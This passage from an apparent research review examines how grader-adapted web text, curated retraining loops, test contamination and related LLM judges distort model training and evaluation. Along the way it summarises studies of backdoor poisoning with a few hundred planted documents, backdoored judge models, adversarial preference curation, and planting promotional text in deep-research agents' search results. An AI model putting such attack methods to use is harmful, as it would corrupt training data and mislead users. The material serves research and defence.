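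The fault seems to start with the large model that supplies the scores. Three people scored each of 100 pages using the same criteria as the model, and the model's scores averaged 0.77 points higher than theirs. This probably overstates the usual gap, because the researchers picked the pages whose scores changed most after restyling, where a grader is most likely to go wrong. Still, a small classifier trained to copy inflated scores will also score pages too high.

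The researchers warn that someone could use this weakness to get propaganda or harmful text into training data. Ordinary authors are more likely to trigger it by accident, because GEO guides recommend headings, a neutral tone, and a summary at the top, which make a page look somewhat more like an encyclopedia article. The position of the text may also matter, because the model underlying all three classifiers can process only 512 tokens, or about 400 words, at a time. Unless the developer splits up a long page, the classifier will probably process only the beginning.

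However, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not score any pages edited for GEO. This test would be easy to run, since researchers have already produced thousands of pages in before-and-after versions. If the edits lowered the scores, the filters would be unintentionally removing adapted text.

### Search spam in a training corpus

There is some direct evidence that text written for search engines gets into training data. *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that a team in Qatar trained on about a trillion tokens of Arabic, English and computer code. The team's first filter applied 20 rules on features such as sentence counts and punctuation, and it caught a good deal of advertising because adverts repeat the same words. The second filter looked for offensive and adult content. The team reports that some advertising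 and search engine optimization (SEO) content passed both filters.

They then built a classifier following the FineWeb-Edu approach, using a sample of a million Arabic pages. Removing the pages that scored 0 or 1 cut about 20% of the data. When they looked through the rejected pages, they found adverts and adult content that the earlier filters had missed.

The team made that final cut and switched to the smaller set only after the main model had gone through the full trillion tokens twice. The model had therefore probably trained twice on some of the adverts and SEO pages before the classifier removed them.

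The report doesn't give the number of SEO pages or how many of them scored 2 or more and stayed in the data, so the problem could be minor or serious. The classifier was right only about 70% of the time on test pages, and a well-written SEO article about a school subject might score quite highly. These pages were presumably written for ordinary search engines, not AI answer systems.

None of the studies described here traces a page written for GEO into a training corpus. Researchers could plant articles as the Fudan team did, leave them online for about a year, and search for their distinctive phrases in public datasets built from later crawls. Publishing plain and GEO-style versions of each article would also show whether the style affected what the filters kept.

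## What happens to models trained on selected text

If adapted pages pass the filters, as some search spam did in the Arabic corpus, their effect depends on what the next model learns from them. Researchers have often trained models on the output of earlier models, keeping either every output or only those that a person or program preferred. None of these experiments used pages written for AI graders, but they show how a retraining loop, in which each model learns partly from the selected outputs of earlier ones, can change a model over time.

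### Model collapse

In the best-known experiment, from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) kept all the text their models generated. They started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, had it write another, and so on.

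Given a passage about medieval English church towers, the first model continued with slightly muddled architectural history. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The researchers call this decline model collapse. A model first loses rare cases, and later its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

Rare cases vanish first because each model learns from a limited sample. Suppose one tent review in 1,000 explains how to mend a zip, and each model learns from 1,000 reviews that the previous model wrote. Even if every model reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly, the chance that a given set has no zip advice is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A model trained on such a set can't learn the advice, so it disappears permanently. Advice that appears in one review in ten lasts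 for a long time, but its share drifts a little in each generation. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the loop runs long enough, only one kind of review survives.

Real models also make errors because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit. The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the loss faster. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so unusual wording tends to drop out even when a model has learned it.

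In a second version, they mixed a random 10% of the original articles into every generation's training data. Performance then fell only slightly.

### Keeping the old data

In the first version, each generation's text replaces everything before it. But on the web, old pages mostly stay online, and archived crawls keep copies of those that don't. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data with adding to it. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of stories as large as the original, and the next model trained either on the new set alone or on all the sets so far.

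The models' error on real test stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. This held for every model size and setting tested.

They also worked out why in a much simpler case, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error. If they accumulate, the newest data in generation *i* make up 1/*i* of the training set, and the squared error they add is proportional to 1/*i*². The total is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which is less than 1.65. The table gives the approximate error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column is for training sets that grow just as fast but contain only the latest model's output.

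| Generation | New data replace old | Larger set, all from latest model | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

This is a strong reply to the claim that training on a web full of machine-written text must ruin models, but it has limits. The language models had at most 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

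Synthetic data can limit a model's improvement even when its error stays bounded. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a theoretical result known as strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, because a model could stop improving without getting worse.

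Some of the fastest reported collapses may result from a software setting. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the same language model through two self-training loops that differed in one line of code. The fraction of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations in one loop, but ended at 0.95 in the other.

The line set the seed, the number from which software derives its random choices. With one fixed seed, a popular text-generation program made the same random draws for every text in a batch, so the same phrases turned up in unrelated texts. Training made those phrases more likely, and in the next generation the same draws favoured them again. When each text had its own seed, all seven models that had lost variety under the fixed seed kept it. Liu and Han also found signs of the fault in the released data of one peer-reviewed collapse study. The fault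 probably doesn't explain the jackrabbits, since ordinary beam search makes no random draws.

The loop was still unsafe with a fixed seed. Of the eight models tested, five drifted slowly, as the theory predicts, and three became incoherent within three generations even though their variety scores stayed high. A developer who tracked only repeated phrases would have missed the incoherence.

### Retraining on preferred outputs

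The first two studies involved no selection among outputs. Graders are meant to favour some texts over others, so experiments with selection are closer to the loop this report examines.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from how people use the image generator Midjourney. A user asks for a picture, receives four and has one enlarged. The enlarged pictures go into a public dataset, and a later model may train on them. The paper proves that if developers repeatedly retrain a model only on outputs selected this way, the model converges on whatever the selector scores highest, and the differences in score among its outputs disappear.

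Suppose reviews come in two styles, A and B, and each makes up half of a model's output. A selector compares random pairs and keeps one review from each. When the styles differ, A wins 60% of the time. The next model learns from the reviews that were kept, so:

next share of A = share² + 2 × share × (1 − share) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both reviews are in style A, and the second covers mixed pairs. Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. The table also shows the results when a fifth of each round's training data is fresh human text, split evenly between the styles.

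| Round | Selected text only | One fifth fresh human text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Eventually | 1 | 0.68 |

A selector's mild preference for style A is enough to eliminate style B if no fresh text enters the loop. A small amount of fresh text prevents this, but it anchors the mix only if the selector hasn't influenced it. If human authors have also begun to write for the selector, so that 60% of the fresh text is in style A, style A's share settles at 75%.

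The model is trained only on the texts the selector keeps, not on the selector's scores, yet Ferbach and colleagues show that the effect closely resembles training against a reward model. Their analysis treats the score as a measure of what users want. If the score is only a proxy for that, the same mathematics implies that the model will be optimized for the proxy, which risks the over-optimization seen in laboratory tests of reward models.

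The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. When the selector favoured aeroplanes, the model ended up producing little else. In another test, the selector favoured any picture that an image classifier could label with confidence, whatever the label. This rule didn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the model's output became steadily more uneven. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average score still rose a little.

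Quality classifiers partly reward style, so they could narrow a model's output in the same unintended way.

### When some of the selection is hostile

Selectors may also work against the users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform, knowing that the rival will train on those choices.

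In the two-style example, suppose some hostile selectors always choose B. Style A's overall win rate is then 0.6 times the fraction of selectors that are honest, so it drops below one half once more than a sixth are hostile. If 10% are hostile, style A still takes over, but more slowly. If 20% are hostile, its share falls from 0.50 to 0.49, then to 0.48, and eventually to zero, even though four fifths of the selectors prefer it.

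Wei and Zhang's general result is that the model still moves towards what honest users want if hostile and honest preferences are positively correlated. If they are negatively correlated, that guarantee fails, and the model may swing back and forth or move away.

The researchers then tested attacks on CIFAR-10, with simulated users who ranked the image classes in a fixed order, aeroplanes first. The attacker could reverse 20% of the recorded preferences. Random reversals did limited damage, and the model still produced a reasonable number of aeroplanes and cars. When an algorithm picked which preferences to reverse, the model produced mostly the classes users liked least. The pictures still looked fine, so a check on image quality would not have revealed the attack.

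Adding real data pulled the output back towards the mix of classes in the real pictures, but not towards what users preferred. The two-style example behaves similarly. With 20% hostile selectors and a fifth of the text fresh and evenly split between the styles, style A settles at about 0.46. The fresh text prevents a takeover here but doesn't restore the honest majority's preference.

The attack may be harder in practice. The experiments assume the attacker knows how many of the reversed choices will reach the training data, and the theory assumes every round of training finds the best possible fit. The experiments also used pictures and didn't require anyone to write anything, whereas a marketer who floods the web with promotional reviews changes which texts exist as well as which ones get selected.

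### When the selector's taste changes

The honest selectors discussed so far had fixed preferences, but in practice people get used to what they see, and developers train new graders with the help of earlier models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences drift towards the model's output. With selected text alone, the result then depends on where the loop began. In one run, users started out preferring aeroplanes, and aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the pictures to more than 95% in 20 rounds. In another, users started out preferring cats, and cats came to dominate the pictures.

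With enough outside data, the starting point no longer affects the outcome. As in performative prediction, the proof requires the system to respond weakly enough to its own output. This condition is very demanding, because even with extremely mild selection, more than five sixths of the data must come from outside. In the experiments, 90% real pictures kept the classes close to balanced. With 50%, four less favoured classes shrank but came nowhere near collapse, falling from 10% each to between 6% and 8%.

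There is some evidence of a related effect in working language models. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, tested 102 models on 42 kinds of product. Models tend to answer Nike when asked to name a brand of running shoe, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In 26 of the 42 categories, the brand they recommended differed from the one they named.

Parikh followed three models whose developers had published each stage of training. The recommendations moved by 11 to 24 points during preference training, when a model learns which of two answers is better. The preference data contained almost no brands. Models also changed choices that didn't involve brands, switching from ketchup to pesto when asked to choose a sauce.

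Parikh suspects that the taste comes from the judge models that decided which answers were better, but doesn't know exactly how it arises. If Parikh is right, a judge can pass on preferences that nobody intended and that a search of the training data wouldn't reveal. A tent brand might then gain or lose recommendations depending on how well it fits a model's general taste, whatever its maker publishes. But these developers chose the preference data on purpose, so the finding doesn't show that text from the open web has the same effect.

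### How many documents it takes

Whether a few hundred pages can matter among billions depends on what they teach. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether so few can matter in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training data that linked a particular phrase to nonsense. An attack counted as successful if the model produced nonsense after the phrase and behaved normally otherwise.

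The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up 0.00016% of their data, but this dilution offered almost no protection. The number of planted documents also mattered much more than their share when the researchers attacked a later stage of training.

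The study doesn't show that 250 promotional pages can make a model recommend a tent. The planted phrase had one meaning in the training data, and no ordinary document contradicted it. A tent brand's pages have to compete with customers' complaints and rival brands' advertising, so their share of the training text about tents probably matters a good deal. The brand also wants to affect the model's answers to ordinary questions, which people write without its pages in mind.

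An invented term might be a closer match. The Fudan researchers' made-up concept did well in live search, probably because no other pages mentioned it. A model might learn such a term from a few documents for the same reason, but none of these studies tested that.

The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a marketer's pages have to get past a crawler and several filters. According to Anthropic's account of the work, getting text into the data is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents, and the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of the planted behaviours, and the researchers didn't test whether any would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

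### Synthetic text that developers choose

Many developers produce machine-written text for training on purpose, which suggests that it isn't always harmful. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) took web pages that had passed basic filters and had a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, work out what each page was for and write a better version. They kept the top 10% of the rewrites and mixed them with the top 10% of the original pages. About 82% of the added text came from pages that the usual quality filter would have discarded.

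The table shows average scores on 22 standard tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. All models of a given size trained on the same number of tokens, so those with a smaller amount of distinct text repeated it more often.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best rewrites only | 27.0 | 31.7 | not tested |
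| Originals and rewrites | 29.9 | 37.5* | 44.5 |
| Best originals from twice as many pages | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |
| Originals and Wikipedia-style versions | 28.5 | 36.8* | not tested |

*With 60% originals. With equal parts, the scores were 36.4 for the rewrites and 36.0 for the Wikipedia-style versions.

The gain from mixing in rewrites grew with the size of the model, and the mixture did better than doubling the supply of web pages. Rewrites alone did worse than originals alone, which fits the evidence from retraining loops that original data is worth keeping. Some of the gain may also come from knowledge the larger model added when rewriting the pages, rather than from better writing.

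Synthetic data has since become so routine that developers build general tools for it. Nvidia's *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a framework for generating synthetic text and other media.

Synthetic text that a developer chooses for training differs from text that website owners adapt for AI graders in who controls it and what they measure, though a chatbot can produce much the same page for either. A developer can train one model with the rewrites and one without, and drop the rewrites if they don't help. An author who adapts a page checks whether its ranking improves and has no reason to care how it affects a future model. Adapted pages also arrive unlabelled, so the developer can't easily vary how much of the training data they make up.

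Labels also helped Nguyen and colleagues choose among the rewrites. They trained a new classifier that used random rewrites as its examples of ordinary text, so a style shared by all the rewrites couldn't raise a page's score. A developer who doesn't know which web pages their authors have adapted can't make this correction.

None of these studies trained a model on pages edited for generative engine optimization. The nearest comparison is the last row of the table, where a language model changed only the style of medium-quality web pages, to that of Wikipedia. Adding these pages to the originals changed the score by between −0.4 and +0.6 points compared with training on the originals alone. Wikipedia style therefore had little effect on the models trained on it, although it raised pages' scores with three public quality classifiers.

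## Contaminated tests and leaderboards

Developers usually choose training data by how well the resulting models do on standard tests. FineWeb-Edu's developers picked their cut-off that way, and Nguyen and colleagues used 22 tests to show that rewritten web pages were worth adding. If AI graders also distort the test results, developers may keep a filter or release a model for the wrong reasons. This distortion can happen when a filter lets test questions into the training data, when a search engine leads an agent to the answers, or when the judge that scores a model is related to the one that helped train it.

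### Filters that favour test questions

Most standard tests are public, and people copy the questions onto exam-preparation sites and forums, where crawlers find them. A page with a question, its answer and a short explanation looks a lot like good teaching material. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, tested whether quality classifiers rate such pages highly.

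They took 15 questions from MMLU (school and university subjects), 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 10 from GPQA (advanced science). They turned each question and its solution into a separate document and mixed these 35 documents with 99,965 ordinary web pages. Four quality classifiers then ranked all 100,000.

The classifier behind DCLM, a widely used public dataset, ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high, though less consistently. The researchers' own classifier did not noticeably favour them.

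The likely reason is what each classifier learned from. DCLM's good examples were chatbot-style instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Both are full of short questions followed by direct answers. FineWeb-Edu's scoring prompt was about usefulness for teaching, a criterion that also suits exam questions. The prompt for the researchers' own classifier covered accuracy, clarity, grammar and usefulness to a general reader. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't retrain any of the classifiers to check it.

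The 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions made up 0.025% of the documents. Keeping only the top 5% according to DCLM's classifier raises their share to 0.5%, because the filter keeps all 25 questions and removes most of the other pages. A developer who fills the same training budget from a larger crawl filtered this way will therefore train on about 20 times as many leaked questions as one who doesn't filter.

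The evidence from real training data is less clear. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, compared with 1% for OLMo 1. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers used DCLM's classifier, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. Some of the matches don't indicate contamination, because generic questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?" appear in many places. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but Mistral 7B, from another company, also scored 5.4 points higher on them, so the matched questions may simply be easier.

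Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, searched samples of up to a million documents from four training corpora for 13-word sequences from 12 tests. For nine of the tests, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample. MMLU matches were most common in FineWeb-Edu (1.39%), followed by DCLM (0.64%) and two older corpora, OpenWebText (0.58%) and C4 (0.37%). This only partly supports the idea that the newer filters favour test questions, because DCLM was barely ahead of OpenWebText. If the classifier's preference were the only cause, DCLM would come first by a clear margin. The full corpora are much larger than these samples, so they probably contain more of the questions.

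A filter can also raise test scores without admitting any test questions. Kim and colleagues kept the 20% of DCLM's documents whose vocabulary best matched that of seven tests, and trained a small model on them. It averaged 4.1 points higher on those tests than a model trained on a random selection. When they first removed documents that overlapped with test items, the gain was still 3.4 points. Scores on four other tests changed much less, so most of the gain was specific to the chosen tests.

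Searching for exact wording also misses paraphrased questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training items that set the same task as a test question or supplied the idea needed to solve it. In the training data for Olmo 3, OLMo 2's successor, they found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a test of simple programming, and for 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. None of the standard methods for removing test questions caught more than 6.5% of these items. Some overlap is unavoidable. For example, one MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of code will include code that does this.

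Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, which was their estimate of how common such duplicates are in real data. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points even on MuSR questions that had no duplicate in the training data. This shows that a leak could raise scores, but they found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so it doesn't show that a leak raised Olmo 3's score.

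Developers have little reason to remove test questions from their training data on their own. Godey and colleagues admit that they left them in because their models would be compared with others whose developers had not removed them thoroughly either. They also deliberately trained one version of their models on the test sets. Even when test questions made up as much as 75% of the data in the last stage of training, the models only moderately outperformed comparable open models.

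### Test answers found by live search

An AI agent that can search the web during a test can find answers to questions it never saw in training. If it searches for a question's wording, a good ranker will tend to return pages that contain that question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes web searches for 513 MMLU questions. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of them, and 13.8% met a stricter standard that also required much of the question's wording to appear.

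Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent, on six medical tests. They distinguished search results pointing to a site likely to host the test, pages with only the question, and pages that also gave the answer. Only pages with the answer consistently helped the agent. It opened such pages for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test based on medical exams, but for fewer than 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA.

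According to the study's main figure, contamination raised scores by up to 4%. This seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on those for which its searches had returned no suspicious sites. But it found the answers to only three of the 149, which could add two points at most. The rest of the gap may reflect differences in the questions' difficulty.

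For MedMCQA, the effect could be larger than 4%. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right, and 72% of the whole test right with search turned off. If it had scored 72% on the leaked questions, its total would have been about five points lower. This estimate is rough because the leaked questions may be easier or harder than average.

Finding the answers doesn't always raise the score by much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the answers could hardly have raised its score. An agent that scored lower without search could have gained much more from the same pages.

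*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) measured the effect under controlled conditions. Three open models answered 135 questions with a small collection of documents to search. In one version, a document contained the correct answer, and in another it contained a wrong answer of the same type in the same place. The models scored 19 to 26 points higher with the correct answer, a gap that combines the help from the correct answer with the harm from the wrong one. In a third version with no planted answers, a 32-billion-parameter model beat a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family by 5 points. That lead disappeared when both could find the correct answer.

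*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent works on the live web, looking things up is part of the ability being tested. An agent that finds a medical guideline and applies it to a patient has done what the test is for, but one that copies the answer from an exam site has not. Both get the same score, so a tester has to check which pages the agent opened. Wang and colleagues also warn that someone could post test answers online to manipulate the results.

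### Judges that share a source with the model they grade

For open-ended tasks such as writing, there is no answer key to leak, so developers often have an LLM judge compare the answers. They also train new models on text written by larger ones. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the model that wrote the training text, here called the teacher, is related to the judge. They consider three kinds of relationship:

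- The teacher and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers built it from the other model or trained it on that model's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students against each other. For each student, the researchers compared the share of wins it got from its own teacher with the average of the shares it got from its own teacher and from its rival's:

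gain = (share from own teacher − average share) / average share

The leakage score is the average of the two students' gains. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and its rival's student 40%, the average share is 50% and the score is 20%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score was 23.6% for one type of student and 27.9% for another. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but with GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. So the bias can be large, but it doesn't appear with every pair of judges.

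The next table covers all three relationships for Mistral 7B students trained on text from GPT-4o and Gemini or from models that had learned from them.

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's output, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
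| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

The score also fell to 5.2% when the student learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers instead of from the teachers' own text. The score was lower for larger students and for mathematics, where there is usually one right answer. When another model rewrote the students' answers in a neutral style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so they seem to respond to a familiar style without recognising its source.

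The leakage score shows that two judges disagree in a predictable direction, but not which of them is right. To check which was right, Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already judged. GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its output more often than it wrongly ruled against them, by 17.8 points. The evidence from public leaderboards is much more limited. Three models trained on GPT-4's output ranked an average of 1.3 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a GPT-4 judge, than on LMArena, where people vote.

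Preference leakage could also happen by accident, since the web contains a lot of text by the models that later act as judges. Li and colleagues found that the bias grew with the share of one teacher's text in the student's training data, with no clear minimum share. But they tested fine-tuning data rather than a web crawl, where text from many models and people would probably dilute any one judge's style.

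### Judges trained on tainted text

A judge also learns from data, which someone could tamper with. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden signal in some of a set of graded answers, then trained small judge models on the whole set. They also trained a chatbot to include the signal in everything it wrote, and checked whether the judges gave it higher scores.

In the case closest to web publishing, the attacker can write text but can't choose its grade, so the researchers put the signal only into answers that already had top grades. When the signal was a rare word, the chatbot's average score rose from 1.3 to 2.3 out of 5. The study reports this one-point rise as 20% inflation because it is a fifth of the scale. When the signal was a writing style or a type of sentence structure, the score did not rise.

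This is weak evidence of a threat from ordinary web pages. The researchers altered 10% of the judge's training data, far more than a marketer could expect to control, and the altered answers didn't have to get through a crawler or a filter. The attack was much stronger when the attacker could also change the grades, which a web author can't do.

The writing-style result is the most relevant to grader-adapted text, because writers who follow the same advice on generative engine optimization spread a style rather than a secret word. However, the experiment tested for a deliberate backdoor. A judge could still learn a general preference for a common style in other ways, as the retrievers trained on relevance labels did.

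### Whether an automatic judge can stay independent

Dietz argues that choosing an unrelated judge won't prevent preference leakage for long, because developers can build any automatic judge into the systems it is supposed to test. Researchers first check that a judge agrees with human assessors on existing search systems. Once developers build that judge into their next systems, those systems share its preferences, so the original check no longer shows that the judge's scores can be trusted.

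Building an LLM judge into a system can improve it. Dietz cites an experiment in which an LLM judge reordered the results of search systems entered in a 2024 research competition, and human assessors preferred the new order for several of the systems. A high score from the same judge may therefore be partly deserved, but the score alone can't show how much of it is.

Using several judges or varying their instructions doesn't solve the problem, because developers can copy those measures too. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language summary of the argument, adds that judges from different model families are still trained on much of the same text. Human judgments remain outside the system being tested because a developer can't run a human assessor inside a search engine.

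But developers can build old human judgments into their systems. A reward model is an attempt to do that, and training against it can go too far. Human judgments protect a test when people make them after the system is finished, and Dietz does call for fresh ones in every round of evaluation. A secret automatic judge might offer some of the same protection for a while, since developers can't copy it directly. The argument also includes no estimate of how far a leaderboard would drift without these checks.

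The case for LLM judges is that they are cheap, fast and often agree with people. Li and colleagues quote a correlation of 96.7% between the model rankings of Arena-Hard, a test that uses an LLM judge, and those based on people's votes on LMArena's hard prompts. This is a Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two rankings:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

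Suppose an AI judge and people each rank the same 20 models, and the judge places one model six places higher than people do because that model is related to it. Six other models each drop one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 36 + 6 = 42, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is still 0.968. A judge can therefore agree very well with people overall and still badly misplace one model.

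Dietz accepts that LLM judges save money where researchers have recently checked their judgments against those of people on similar systems. For a developer testing hundreds of small changes, paying people to assess each one would rarely be practical. Human assessors are more worth paying for in a final comparison, especially if the scores are close and one of the systems was built with the judge or a related model.

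## Tests of defences for AI systems

A company that runs an AI search engine can't pay people to check every page it finds, so most of its defences have to be automatic. The history of web search suggests testing whether such a defence still works once authors adapt to it, and how much it harms honest authors. Most tests of AI defences so far measure only the harm to honest authors.

### Research agents and user-written pages

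A research agent answers a question by running many searches and writing a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied how easily a stranger could influence these reports. The Cornell Tech researchers gave three open agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including local restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription.

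Between 17% and 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved were on sites with user-written content, mostly Reddit. The agents often retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. One agent retrieved the same product-comparison video for all 11 questions in a group. Among commercial agents, Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12% of its citations from user-written sites, and OpenAI's agent took 0.4%.

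The researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added about 13 words to the extract from one page, recommending an invented product or business. They did not post anything online.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the search returned the altered extract | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Reports citing the page, when returned | 100% | 73% | 60% |
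| Reports naming the invented item, when returned | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Reports naming the invented item, all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |

According to the study's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted text. In its tables, these figures are the share of reports that name the invented item, counting only runs in which the search returned the altered extract. Someone who had altered one page would have a success rate closer to the last row.

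The topic made a large difference. When the search returned the altered extract, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the searches never returned the altered page, because user-written pages rarely recurred on that topic. But when one agent answered a more varied set of 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, it recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports.

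The simplest defence is to ignore user-written sites. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them for one agent, which then used 10.2 web addresses per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search for replacements. Text planted on those sites could no longer reach the agent, but a spammer could move to one that wasn't blocked.

Zhang and colleagues say that blocking makes the reports worse, but a judging model's average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that such scores mostly reflect the quality of the writing and would not show the loss of first-hand advice. This is plausible, since a camper's post about a leaking seam may be the most useful thing online about a tent, but it leaves unknown how much blocking harms the reports.

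Filters that look for suspicious text did poorly. Given one altered and one ordinary extract, the best of three simple detectors would pick out the altered one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The altered extracts were more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter that removes odd-looking text would discard real people's advice and keep the planted recommendation. A language model might do better at screening, but the researchers only estimated how much computation it would add. Checking every retrieved page would increase an agent's model calls by 33% to 61%.

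They also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. An altered report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions were to each other. But two reports on the same question will be alike anyway, so a second clean run on that question would be a better comparison. A search company also wouldn't normally have a clean report to compare with.

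### Old spam and text aimed at language models

Spam written for ordinary search engines seems to be a smaller problem for AI search. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, collected 1,000 spam sites that had each reached Google's top 50 results for a particular query. The sites used five familiar tricks, including cloaking, link farms and keyword stuffing. The researchers sent each query to nine AI search tools three times.

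Of the attempts that reached the search stage, 98.2% failed there because the results didn't include the spam site. Across all stages, the tools blocked 99.78% of attempts.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the tools recognised spam. The researchers chose each site because it ranked well on Google for one exact query, and AI search tools usually reword the query before searching. When Chen and colleagues ran reworded queries on Google, about 98% no longer returned the spam site. Rewording alone could therefore explain much of the result. An honest page from Google's top 50 might disappear nearly as often, but the study didn't include honest pages for comparison.

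ChatGPT let through none of the spam, partly because it didn't run a search for 76% of the queries. In most of those cases, it treated the query as a statement rather than a search request.

A second experiment tested text aimed at language models. Chen and colleagues built 450 websites that promoted different brands of the same product. Some had one of seven edits meant to appeal to AI search, and the others were unedited or used an old spam trick. The most successful pages either had short blocks of text or repeated the reworded queries a tool was likely to use. In several tools, these pages accounted for at least twice as many successes as the unedited pages.

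This study's two experiments can't be compared directly, though later work cites the study as evidence that AI search stops traditional spam but lets through text aimed at language models. In the second experiment, the researchers told the tools to search only their own websites, so the pages had no outside competition. They also reported what share of the successes came from each edit, not how often each edit succeeded. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, both of which refused to open the researchers' websites.

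### Detectors trained on rewritten pages

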